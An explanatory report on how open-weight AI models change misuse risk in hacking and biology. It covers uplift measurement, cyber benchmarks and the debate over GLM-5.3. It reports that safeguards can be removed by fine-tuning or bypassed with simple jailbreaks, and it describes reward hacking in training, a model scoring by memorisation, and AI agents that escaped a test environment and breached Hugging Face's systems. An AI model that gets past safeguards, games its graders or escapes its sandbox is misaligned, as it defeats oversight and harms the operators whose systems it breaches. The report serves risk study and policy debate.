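# How open-weight AI models change misuse risk in hacking and in biology

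## Open weights, misuse uplift and how uplift is measured

An AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, an algorithm runs the model over huge amounts of text, code or images and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose developer lets anyone download the weights, such as DeepSeek's R1, Meta's Llama 4 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights private, and people use the model through an app or a programming interface.

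Researchers and governments have argued for several years over how much open-weight models help people who intend harm, and much of the argument concerns hacking and biology. In hacking, a computer can often check immediately whether an attempt worked. Biological work also takes materials, time and hands-on skill. In both fields, the useful question is what a malicious person can do with the model that they could not do without it.

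### What publication permits

"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code. Outsiders therefore cannot rebuild the model from scratch, but they can alter it, which is enough for most purposes. A user can train the model further on new data (fine-tuning), compress it to fit cheaper hardware, run it with no connection to the developer, and pass copies on. Licences may forbid particular uses, but Özcan and colleagues doubt that developers can enforce them, and cite the Chinese military's alleged use of Meta's models against the licence terms.

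These freedoms are also why so many people want open models. A hospital can process patient records on its own machines instead of sending them to an outside company. A university or small firm that downloads weights also avoids the cost of training a model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) puts the computing bill for training Meta's Llama 2 series at around $6 million, and the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of leading models at hundreds of millions. Researchers who study a model's inner workings need its weights. An experiment on a closed model may become unrepeatable once the developer retires the model, but no one else can change a researcher's downloaded copy or cut off access to it.

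Open weights also help defenders. *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), gives the example of SecurityBERT, a fine-tuned open model that detects cyber threats while keeping sensitive data private. But Kapoor and colleagues point out that some kinds of research also need the training data, and that developers of open models generally lack the user feedback that helps closed developers improve theirs.

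### Which safeguards survive publication

Developers protect their models with two kinds of safeguards. Model-level safeguards are built into the weights. The usual one is training the model to refuse harmful requests; another is training-data filtering, which removes dangerous material before the model learns from it. System-level safeguards operate outside the model, and whoever hosts the model controls them. They include filters on questions and answers, monitoring for suspicious use, identity checks and account bans.

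Once the weights are public, the developer's system-level safeguards no longer constrain anyone who runs a private copy. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can trivially disable a filter shipped with the weights. Refusal training is part of the weights themselves, but fine-tuning can undo it. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the work onerous. NTIA cited a cost of less than $200 for removing the safety training from one mid-sized version of Llama 2. Training-data filtering looks more durable because it leaves no hidden knowledge for fine-tuning to recover, though it also has limits.

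Closed models are still vulnerable. The *International AI Safety Report*'s update on technical safeguards (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that sophisticated attackers got past the safeguards of leading models about half the time when they had ten attempts. But the host of a closed model can still notice the attack, patch the hole and ban the account.

The size of the largest open models offers some protection against misuse. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that these models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, which limits who can modify them. Their framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open models. But they also note that one capable team can remove a model's safeguards and republish it for everyone else. Casper and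 colleagues count thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

Releasing a model's weights is also permanent. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Hosting sites can delist a model, which stops many casual users, but copies on private disks keep working and their owners can share them again. Because a developer can release weights later but can't recall them, there is an argument for going slowly. In August 2026, for example, Z.AI first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, and published the full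 weights only after the safety evaluations were complete.

### Uplift and marginal risk

People in the field use the word "uplift" loosely. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares the definitions in circulation and finds that they conflict: the research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI Security Institute means help to bad actors with real-world harm, and OpenAI has used the word for the improvement of one model version over another. For misuse, the definition that matters is a subtraction:

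Misuse uplift = chance of success with the model − chance of success with the best alternative

The best alternative to a model depends on the person. A beginner's may be a search engine, a textbook and an older AI model, while a professional criminal's may be a skilled colleague. The same model can therefore give large uplift to the beginner and none to the criminal.

The marginal risk of a new release is found by the same subtraction, with everything already available as the baseline. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30% of a group of would-be attackers succeed at a task with a newly published model, and 25% succeed with what they could already use, including earlier open models and any closed models whose safeguards they can get past. The release adds 5 percentage points rather than 30, because most of those who succeed with the new model would have succeeded without it.

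Now suppose only 10% would succeed with no AI at all. AI as a whole then adds 20 percentage points, of which 15 were already there before the new release and 5 come from the new model. Someone deciding whether to publish this model needs the 5-point figure, while a government assessing how much AI has increased the overall danger needs the 20-point figure. Quite a lot of disagreement about open weights comes from people using one figure to answer the other question.

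The subtraction can also miss risk that builds up over several releases. Since nobody can withdraw an open model, each release permanently becomes part of the baseline for the next comparison. Five releases that each add 5 points add 25 in total, even though no single one looks alarming. Bengio and colleagues (2026) warn about this accumulation, and Tse and colleagues want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically instead of judging each release only against the last.

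Percentage points also leave out how many people try and how much damage each success does. A 5-point gain in the success rate of a common fraud is a very different risk from the same gain for a weapon that could kill thousands.

### Four kinds of evidence

A model's abilities are easy to measure, but its uplift, meaning how much it adds to what a person can do, is much harder to measure. A model may answer a laboratory question better than specialists do, yet a beginner given that answer may still ruin the experiment. An expert hacker may save time but gain little else from a model that only matches their own skill. Claims about misuse rest on four kinds of evidence, some of which measure uplift more directly than others.

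Question benchmarks are the cheapest tests to run. Testers give the model a fixed set of questions and compare its score with that of human experts, and they can reuse the set on each new model. For some years low scores were reassuring, because a model that did worse than experts on biology questions was unlikely to transform what a novice could do. That reassurance has mostly gone. According to a post on the website of the AI evaluation group METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But a high score does not establish that a model gives novices uplift. In a laboratory trial later that year, novices with AI help did not do significantly better across the core tasks than novices with only the internet.

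A second approach is to test the model acting alone. Testers give it tools and a goal, such as breaking into a cyber range (a simulated computer network built for such tests), and record how far it gets. If a person would only need to start the model and wait, its solo success rate is close to the rate that person would achieve with it. If the task also involves physical work, the test covers only the part done on a computer. Either way, measuring uplift also requires knowing how well the person would have done without the model, which this test doesn't show.

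Solo tests of open models can also miss what an attacker could do with a modified version. Tse and colleagues point out that standard tests of the released model give only a lower bound on the worst it can do, and they want developers to attack and fine-tune their own models before release. OpenAI tried this with gpt-oss and reported that the maliciously fine-tuned versions stayed below its threshold for high capability.

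Only uplift trials measure success rates both with and without AI. Researchers randomly assign people to work with AI or without it, then compare the results. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run such studies, and the interviews revealed serious limitations. Real attackers do not volunteer, so students and professionals stand in for them. A trial can test only a few routes to harm, and finding no uplift on one is weak evidence about the rest. The company behind a model may update it during the trial. Participants assigned to work without AI can cheat at home, and even honest ones may encounter it because search engines now include it, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) notes.

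Small samples also limit what these trials can detect. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. In a trial of 110 people, split evenly, the invented numbers above would give a 95% margin of error on the difference of about 17 points either way, much larger than the true effect of 5 points. Detecting that effect four times out of five would take roughly 2,500 people at the customary standard of significance, and about 4,200 at the stricter one that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets for novel claims. So "no significant effect" in a typical trial means that the researchers did not find a large uplift, but they could have missed a small one.

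Trials are slow as well. The one METR describes cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, during which four new frontier models came out. METR proposes a large trial about every six months, with quicker tests in between, reasoning that a developer can tighten safeguards later if a trial's results are worrying. METR acknowledges that this doesn't work for releases that nobody can roll back. Open-weight models would therefore need a trial before release.

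Real incidents are the fourth kind of evidence, and the only kind that involves actual criminals. They can show that a harm occurs without the need for an experiment. For example, Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. But it is rarely clear from an incident whether the offender would have succeeded without the model. Records also probably miss more misuse of open models than of closed ones, because a company that hosts a closed model can search its logs for abuse, while nobody keeps logs for a model on a private computer. Few known cases of misuse with open models may therefore mean either that misuse is rare or that it is rarely detected. Özcan and colleagues similarly argue that the absence of a catastrophe so far does not show that the models are safe.

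### From the 2024 assessments to the 2026 report

Kapoor and colleagues gave the idea of marginal risk its most influential form in February 2024. Their authors came mostly from universities, with some from Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, companies that publish or host open models. They asked anyone claiming a danger from open models to take six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
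2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Show evidence of the added risk.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to it.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse against their framework and found the analysis incomplete in six. They wrote that this made the six studies insufficient to demonstrate an added risk, but not wrong. Using the framework themselves, they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws and considerable for fake sexual images of real people. The judgement on software flaws assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that stronger models would not upset the balance between attack and defence. They acknowledged that the framework does not weigh risks against benefits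 and cannot handle dangers that nobody has thought of.

The US government adopted much the same test. In a July 2024 report, NTIA judged open models by the risk they added beyond that of closed models and other existing technology. It found that no current model, open or closed, offered uplift in biology over information on the internet, and it called the marginal risk in hacking unclear. NTIA (2024) recommended that the government monitor the risks without restricting the open models then available. FedScoop reported that the evidence did not settle whether restrictions were warranted or rule them out for the future. NTIA also wanted officials to track how long open models take to match new abilities in closed ones.

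Those findings describe the models of 2024. During 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added safeguards to new models because their tests could no longer rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons. These test results don't prove uplift, but they differ greatly from NTIA's finding of none.

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded a broad consensus that marginal risk was the right measure for open models. The February 2026 report is more guarded, presenting marginal risk as one approach among others and a hard one to apply. Bengio and colleagues accept that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous. They say developers should evaluate the risks before publishing weights, with extra testing to allow for people who fine-tune the model and remove its protections. They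 also estimate that open models are less than a year behind closed ones on prominent benchmarks. If that holds, an ability that first appears behind a closed model's filters and account bans will be available without those safeguards within about a year.

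## The view that open weights add most to hacking, because results can be checked

Open models have caught up with earlier closed models at hacking in well under a year. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, estimated the lag at four to seven months. Its US counterpart, CAISI, judged the open model GLM-5.2 to be level with a closed model released four months earlier in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). AISI concludes that publishing the weights of a highly capable hacking model creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

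Developers of closed models have made more pointed forecasts. In August 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *The Defender's Window* that open models were only a few months behind in hacking, and that the next one "seems likely to significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The post linked to GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had just announced. OpenAI predicted in an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, that AI-enabled attacks would become "far more widespread and sophisticated" within months.

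In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without help. (An exploit is a working way to turn a software flaw into unauthorised access or control.) Anthropic gave the model only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Five months later Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3, an open model, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could build such exploits too. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never worked on safeguarded Claude models. They judged that releasing GLM-5.3 with such weak safeguards gives malicious actors significantly more hacking ability, but accepted that defenders could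 benefit too.

Bengio and colleagues reported that skilled attackers often get past closed models' safeguards. Such attackers could also have removed stronger refusal training from GLM-5.3. Weak safeguards mostly matter for people who lack that skill, because they can use the model without modifying it.

Some people outside the AI companies share the worry. The security researcher Joshua Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that privately run agents could help criminals with many tasks, from breaking into a network to expanding their access inside it. A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that governments should prepare for a world where everyone has a model of roughly this strength on a desktop computer. It calls keeping such models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and recommends that governments work on better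 defences instead. People can therefore accept the forecast without supporting restrictions on open weights.

OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, and they stand to gain if customers and governments distrust open ones. Brockman's post advising defenders features OpenAI's products, though it adds that competitors offer alternatives. According to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills*, OpenAI had also filed confidentially for a share listing and had to justify a valuation of $852 billion to investors. Gizmodo's *The Solution to AI Doing Bad Cybercrimes Is Even More AI* mocked the sales pitch but conceded that Brockman might be right about the danger.

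Z.ai has a commercial interest too. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that Z.ai's shares rose more than 2,000% between their January listing and late June, as GLM-5.2 drew attention for nearing the leading US models. Z.ai can therefore use high hacking scores as advertising, while its rivals can use them as a warning. AISI's findings on the lag carry more weight because it has no model to sell, but they cover what models can do, not how many more attacks will succeed.

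### Propose, test, try again

Hacking suits AI models partly because much of it consists of checkable tasks, whose success a computer can confirm quickly, reliably and at little expense. For example, a model can propose an input that should make a program crash, and other software can run the program on that input and record what happens. The model then reads the result, revises its proposal and tries again. This tool-assisted search can run all night unattended, whereas a laboratory biologist may wait days for a single result.

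Repetition can turn a low success rate into a high one. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The remaining probability is the chance of at least one success:

Chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt has a 5% chance of working, the chance of at least one success is about 14% with three attempts and about 92% with 50. A model that looks almost useless to someone who can try it only a few times will therefore probably produce something that works for someone who can run it 50 times and check every result.

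Checking matters as much as repetition. A person who can't check 50 proposed answers probably has a good one among them but doesn't know which. If they can act on only one and pick it at random, their chance of success is back to 5%.

Real attempts are not independent, though, so the formula overstates the gain. A model that misunderstands a program on the first try will often misunderstand it in the same way on the fiftieth. In the extreme case, a 5% success rate could mean that the model always succeeds on one target in 20 and never on the other 19, so repetition adds nothing. Feedback from failed attempts can increase the gain, since a good error report can make the next attempt better.

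*ExploitGym* (2026) is a test built from real software flaws, in which a model succeeds only if it gets its own code to run with privileges it should not have. Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3*, the document published with the weights, reports that the model solved 105 of 869 tasks with a two-hour limit on each, and 130 with six hours. If every task had the same chance of being solved, and the extra four hours had worked like two more independent attempts, the total would have reached about 278, a gain of about 173 tasks instead of 25. The comparison is rough because one long run is not the same as three short ones.

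Open weights make this kind of search easier to sustain, because no host can notice the failed attempts and block the user. The user is limited only by the cost of computing. AISI estimates that a very long run on one of its simulated networks cost about $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open, at the developers' list prices. The same run cost about $85 with either of the closed models AISI compared them to.

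### What CyberGym and ExploitBench measure

*CyberGym* (2025) is one of two tests often cited in the argument over GLM-5.3. It uses 1,507 real flaws from 188 software projects. The model receives a project's code and a written description of a flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it. A program then checks whether the expected kind of failure occurs. When the test came out, the best combinations of model and software succeeded on about 20% of the flaws. Z.ai reports 84.5% for GLM-5.3, slightly above the leading closed models in its comparison.

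CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce a flaw that is already known, as the technology company noze points out in *GLM-5.3* (2026). People often describe it as a test of finding vulnerabilities, which is a little misleading. The score also depends heavily on how much information the model gets about the flaw beforehand. In the CyberGym researchers' experiments, one older model scored 3.45% with the least information and 17.12% with the most.

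*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far a model can get from a flaw towards a working attack, using bugs in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) describes the benchmark's scale, which has 16 capabilities in five tiers. From lowest to highest, the tiers are reaching the flawed code, triggering the flaw, gaining limited control inside the program's protective enclosure, gaining access beyond it, and running code of the attacker's choosing. An automatic grader checks each submission, and a model keeps credit for every capability it has reached. The model can therefore concentrate on the next capability, which makes the task almost purely tool-assisted search.

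When ExploitBench appeared in May 2026, the GLM and Kimi models it covered tended to stall after triggering a flaw. Stronger closed models such as GPT-5.5 got one tier further, and only Mythos Preview regularly went all the way. Z.ai's results three months later show how much of that distance GLM-5.3 covered:

| Test, as run or reported by Z.ai | GLM-5.2 (open) | GLM-5.3 (open) | GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) |
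|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, flaws reproduced | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench, average score | 24.4% | 54.4% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in two hours | 29 | 105 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in six hours | 39 | 130 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 has caught up on reproducing known flaws but remains well behind on turning flaws into attacks. Its 54.4% on ExploitBench doesn't mean that it took over 54% of its targets. If the 16 capabilities count equally, a model could score 56% by clearing the first three tiers on every bug without running any code of its own. Kimi K3, another Chinese open model, scored 32.2% in Z.ai's comparison, yet US and UK government testers found that it did not reach the top capability on any of the 41 bugs, as DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. Z.ai credited GLM-5.3 with everything it achieved across three runs on each bug, so the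 ExploitBench figure includes some benefit from repetition, while the CyberGym figure comes from a single run.

GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2 is more relevant to the decision whether to publish it than its gap to GPT-5.6 Sol, because GLM-5.2 was already available to everyone. The rise from 29 to 105 solved tasks is a large addition to what open models could do, but it measures what the model can do by itself, not how much it would help attackers.

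### Practice without human graders

Automatic checking also helps during training, before a model is released. Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and that every gain came from post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of data. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the result, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make successful approaches more likely. If experts had to grade each attempt, their time would limit how much the model could practise, but with software grading, the developer can run as many attempts as its computers allow.

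According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai needed more practice tasks than its staff could build, so it had AI agents build some of them. Other agents checked that each task was solvable and then graded the model's work. Z.ai counted a grader's verdict only if the grader accepted a known correct solution and rejected untouched or unfinished work. The company also had to guard against reward hacking, in which a model learns to satisfy the grader without properly doing the task, because a bad grader can reinforce the wrong behavior thousands of times.

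Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by having it practice on such tasks in controlled environments. Z.ai still says that the model's hacking ability grew "faster than we expected". The unexpected growth seems to have been in building exploits, where GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's scores although Z.ai had mainly been aiming for better coding and flaw-finding.

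Developers also use automatic tests to guide their work. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), which describes a model specialised in cybersecurity, reports that running all of CyberGym after every change took too many resources, so the developers ran 200 representative cases instead. Automatic tests are cheap compared with an expert's time, but running them at this scale still costs money.

GLM-5.2's weights were public before GLM-5.3 existed, so another group with enough computing power and expertise could have tried to train it further in the same way. Few groups have those resources for a model of 753 billion parameters. But Z.ai's results show how much hacking ability further training could draw out of GLM-5.2, and tests of the model as released would not have revealed this.

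Improving the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work can also raise the model's performance without any training. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports the security firm Aisle's claim that its agent system already outperformed Mythos in several tests, and adds that researchers can find many of the same bugs without such models. Aisle stands to gain from that result, and it doesn't prove that an open model would do as well in the same system. But it suggests that a model's ranking in a standard test is a poor guide to the gap between what two well-equipped users could do. AISI made no special effort to optimise the open models it tested, and thinks its results probably understate their maximum ability slightly.

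### Where automatic checking runs out

A model can give an answer that passes a check without having the skill the test is meant to measure. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs examined. Remembering the original code makes a planted change easier to spot, but it would help much less with an undiscovered flaw in real software, because the remembered version contains the flaw too. In some of the runs, memory only supported a finding the model had already made, so not all of the 80% depended on it.

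Depending on the model, between 36% and 83% of the capabilities ExploitBench recorded came through the task's intended flaw, according to noze. The rest are noise for a researcher comparing models, but an attacker would not care which flaw had worked.

The larger problem for this view is that attackers can't check much of a real attack in advance. No program can reliably confirm that a criminal has chosen a profitable target, or that an employee will believe a deceptive message. It is even harder to check whether an intruder has gone unnoticed, because defenders may be watching without reacting. AISI's cyber ranges don't test this, since they have no active defenders and don't penalize a model for setting off alerts.

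Those penalties make repeated attempts less useful. An attacker can privately test an idea on a copy of widely used software as often as they like, but each failure on a company's live network may give them away. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each attempt has the earlier 5% chance of success and each failure has a 10% chance of alerting defenders, who then shut the attack down. Fifty attempts then give about a 34% chance of success instead of 92%, and further attempts add almost nothing. The argument that open weights add most to hacking because results can be checked is therefore much stronger for finding flaws in common software than for carrying out a whole intrusion.

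AI agents may still be able to attack live networks. In the incident that prompted Brockman's post, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They combined previously unknown flaws with passwords and other credentials that had leaked online. Brockman treats this as a preview of what a typical attacker will be able to do in the coming months. But the agents used OpenAI's models rather than open-weight ones, and one successful break-in is weak evidence of how often such attempts would work.

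Sorting results by hand is another bottleneck, at least for people looking for new flaws. During the CyberGym research, models produced 759 inputs that crashed software even after the fix for the original flaw. Researchers eventually confirmed nine previously unknown flaws among them. Only 35 of the inputs still crashed the latest version of the software, which a computer can check by running them again. That left roughly four candidates for people to examine per confirmed flaw. The ratio noze calculates, about 84 crashes per confirmed flaw, overstates the human work because it counts all 759 inputs.

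Sorting findings also takes more of a defender's time than an attacker's. An attacker can check an exploit by running it, and can stop at the first one that works. A defender has to decide which reports are real and which matter most, then repair the software without breaking anything else. Brockman says OpenAI does not want its tools just to produce more findings for people to validate. When the company's model examined his personal website, it listed 13 issues, many probably harmless on their own. Several Chinese security firms and university laboratories contributed to Z.ai's public register of flaws, which held 2,436 findings on 18 August 2026, only 53 of them publicly disclosed.

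## The view that open models speed up hacking without transforming it

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who helps build open models, thinks the warnings about them are exaggerated. On 6 October 2026, a week after Anthropic published its tests of GLM-5.3, he argued in his newsletter, Interconnects, that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Claude Mythos Preview had leaked in April. He thought a leak would have caused more incidents and been bad for society, but that it would have sped up an existing trend without causing a step change in risk.

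Lambert's evidence was GLM-5.3, an open model he considered as dangerous as Mythos had been. Anthropic's figures, as reported in the article *GLM-5.3* on the blog of the web-hosting company Donweb, roughly support the comparison. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, against 56 for Mythos Preview. Anyone had been able to download GLM-5.3 for over a month, but Lambert saw little public sign that much had changed.

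In his view, people who warn about open weights have in effect predicted that today's open models will cripple computer infrastructure and cause harm on a scale AI has not caused before. He proposed testing that prediction against events, and he expected it to be wrong.

Most of the warnings Lambert (2026) had in mind were loosely worded. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* collects several from April. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos, and Anthropic wrote that the fallout from such abilities spreading "could be severe". Neither warning included a deadline or a threshold for damage, so it is hard to say when either would have been proved wrong. Both also concerned software as it stood in April. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, selected defenders had been using Mythos for months to find flaws, so a quiet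 September is only indirect evidence of what criminals would have done with the same ability in the spring.

### Black October

About ten days after Lambert's post, there was a week of alarming security news that people online called "Black October". In *Is this the new cyber normal?*, Silcock (2026) lists the main flaws that became public, including a pair known as PHP2Shell, two in the code-hosting software GitLab, and others in musl (a basic software library) and LiteLLM (a tool for connecting programs to AI models). Human error caused one of the disclosures, when somebody posted details of Linux vulnerabilities in the wrong group chat.

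On 30 October, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was "nervous about it", and that he was no expert on cybersecurity. He mainly regretted using the word "fine". He now expected the software industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it works, and he gave more credit to people in AI safety who had described a new era of instability. He still saw a large difference between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure failing, and he thought the chaos had so far been limited to companies that run large digital products.

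The revision brings Lambert fairly close to some of the people he was criticising. OpenAI had predicted more widespread and more sophisticated attacks, and he accepts that incidents will increase. They still disagree about how bad the damage will get.

Black October is weaker evidence on that question than it first appears, because a flaw can be disclosed without being used in an attack. Disclosures were already rising before GLM-5.3's weights were public. *Microsoft Patch Tuesday July 2026* (Ullrich, 2026) counted 622 flaws in Microsoft's monthly release of fixes, plus another 427 in Chromium, the software underlying Microsoft's browser. Attackers had already exploited two of the 622. A surge in disclosures can mean that defenders are finding and repairing more flaws, which is Lambert's view. He even describes reports of overstretched emergency responders as the system working, which seems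 generous, since too many attacks could also overstretch them.

Attackers did exploit some of October's flaws. Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that hackers linked to China had used PHP2Shell against targets in four countries, compromising 24 firewalls and breaching a network connected to the US government. Two days later, Arghire (2026) reported in *Max-Severity GitLab Vulnerability Exploited Against Alpine Linux* that hackers had used one of the GitLab flaws against the developers of Alpine Linux, a free operating system. These incidents are serious, but they resemble intrusions that happened long before AI could write exploits.

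Lambert has a stake in the argument. He helped build OLMo, a family of fully open models, and his new non-profit, Trillium Labs, works on post-training (Lambert, 2026, *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*). Restrictions on publishing weights could make that work harder. In lecture slides for Harvard students, he gives scientific progress and long-term safety among his reasons for building open models, and adds that it was a distinctive career path (Lambert, 2026, *Open Language Models*). OpenAI and Anthropic have opposing interests, so neither side's forecast is disinterested.

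### Why better exploits might not mean many more successful attacks

Lambert expects open models to speed up hacking rather than transform it, mainly because an exploit is only one step in an attack. He gives the example of an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could copy files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. A criminal with such a page still has to get the right people to visit it, then find something valuable in their files and turn it into money without being caught.

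Suppose a hypothetical theft has five stages, each of which succeeds half the time. The whole theft then succeeds about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). If a model makes the exploit stage certain to succeed and changes nothing else, the success rate rises to about 6%. That would double the number of successful thefts, a large increase in harm to victims, but most attempts would still fail.

If the model raises the chance of success at every stage from 50% to 80%, the whole theft succeeds about 33% of the time, more than ten times as often as before. So the fact that an exploit is one of many steps is reassuring only if models help little with the other steps.

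People who have studied GLM-5.2 disagree about whether it will transform hacking or only speed it up. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, Travis Lanham of the security company Armadin said the model could help intruders move through a network and combine exploits as an elite human attacker would. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security said that much of the AI-generated malware and exploit code seen in real attacks was not very good, and that few criminals had the skill to use AI to massively increase the scale of their attacks.

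An earlier essay, Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, argues that open models have been better at catching up with closed ones on prominent benchmarks than at working reliably as agents in varied situations. Intrusions involve many such situations, so test scores may overstate how well open models would do in a real attack. But the essay grants that concern about a Mythos-level open model is harder to dismiss than earlier scares, which were more hypothetical.

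A second reason to expect an acceleration rather than a transformation is that attackers already had AI tools. Before GLM-5.2, criminals could buy chatbots built for crime, prompts that get past a closed model's safeguards, and stolen access to other people's accounts. Roye Bass of the security firm Halcyon told Axios that they could now download GLM-5.2 and build their own versions of these tools. This mainly saves money and the trouble of dealing with other criminals for those who were already paying for the tools, but it may add much more for those who could not find or afford them.

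Closed models are part of the same baseline. Lambert points out that most publicly documented attacks involving AI have used closed models rather than open ones. This comparison overstates closed models' share a little, though, because their misuse is more likely to become public.

### Defenders running the same models

Defenders can also download open models and use them to examine stolen passwords, customer records or private source code without sending any of it to an AI company. They do not need an invitation to a programme like the one through which Anthropic shared Mythos.

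Hugging Face has used GLM-5.2 in its defensive work. It has a commercial interest in open models because it hosts them, but it also argues for them on security grounds. Its *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* warns that without open models, the most powerful tools would belong to a few well-funded organisations, leaving other defenders weaker than their attackers. It recommends agents that can take only specified actions and need a person's approval for some steps. Defenders can accept these limits fairly easily, since they usually want to avoid breaking their own systems.

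Independent testers have found the models useful for this work. The security company Graphistry reported that GLM-5.2 matched leading US models on cybersecurity investigations, and called it the first open model it would recommend to people who want something close to the best closed models. Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3, though critical, also involved some defence. According to the Donweb article, the researchers used the model to find several unknown flaws in a popular browser, with less than an hour of human attention, and reported them to its developer.

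These examples show that open models help defenders, but not that defenders gain more than attackers. Lambert thinks open models provide balance between the two. Whether they do depends partly on how fast organisations install patches, because attackers can use a flaw on every machine that hasn't been patched.

### What the record of attacks shows

The clearest claim that hackers are using an open model comes from Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026). The researchers said that hacking groups affiliated with the Chinese state were using DeepSeek's models. The groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and for developing advanced malware.

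If AI caused that increase, it fits the acceleration Lambert describes. But the groups may also have hired more people or received new orders during the same period. DeepSeek offers a hosted service as well as downloadable weights, so hackers who used its models did not necessarily run private copies. A Chinese state group might also have got access to a Chinese company's model even if the weights had never been public. The finding is therefore better evidence that AI helps state hackers than that open weights help them.

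The evidence for criminals using GLM-5.2 was more tentative when the model came out in June. Baker said hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get past its safeguards, and Axios saw screenshots of such discussions. These posts show interest and some experimenting, but they don't identify a victim, and people on criminal forums have reasons to boast. The Donweb article found no serious attack that had been publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by 6 October.

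Governments and technology companies have described a broader trend. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was accelerating "the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats". Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets the agencies as believing that nobody can keep powerful hacking abilities away from attackers any longer. The agencies' warning is a judgement about where things are heading, and Lambert could agree with most of it.

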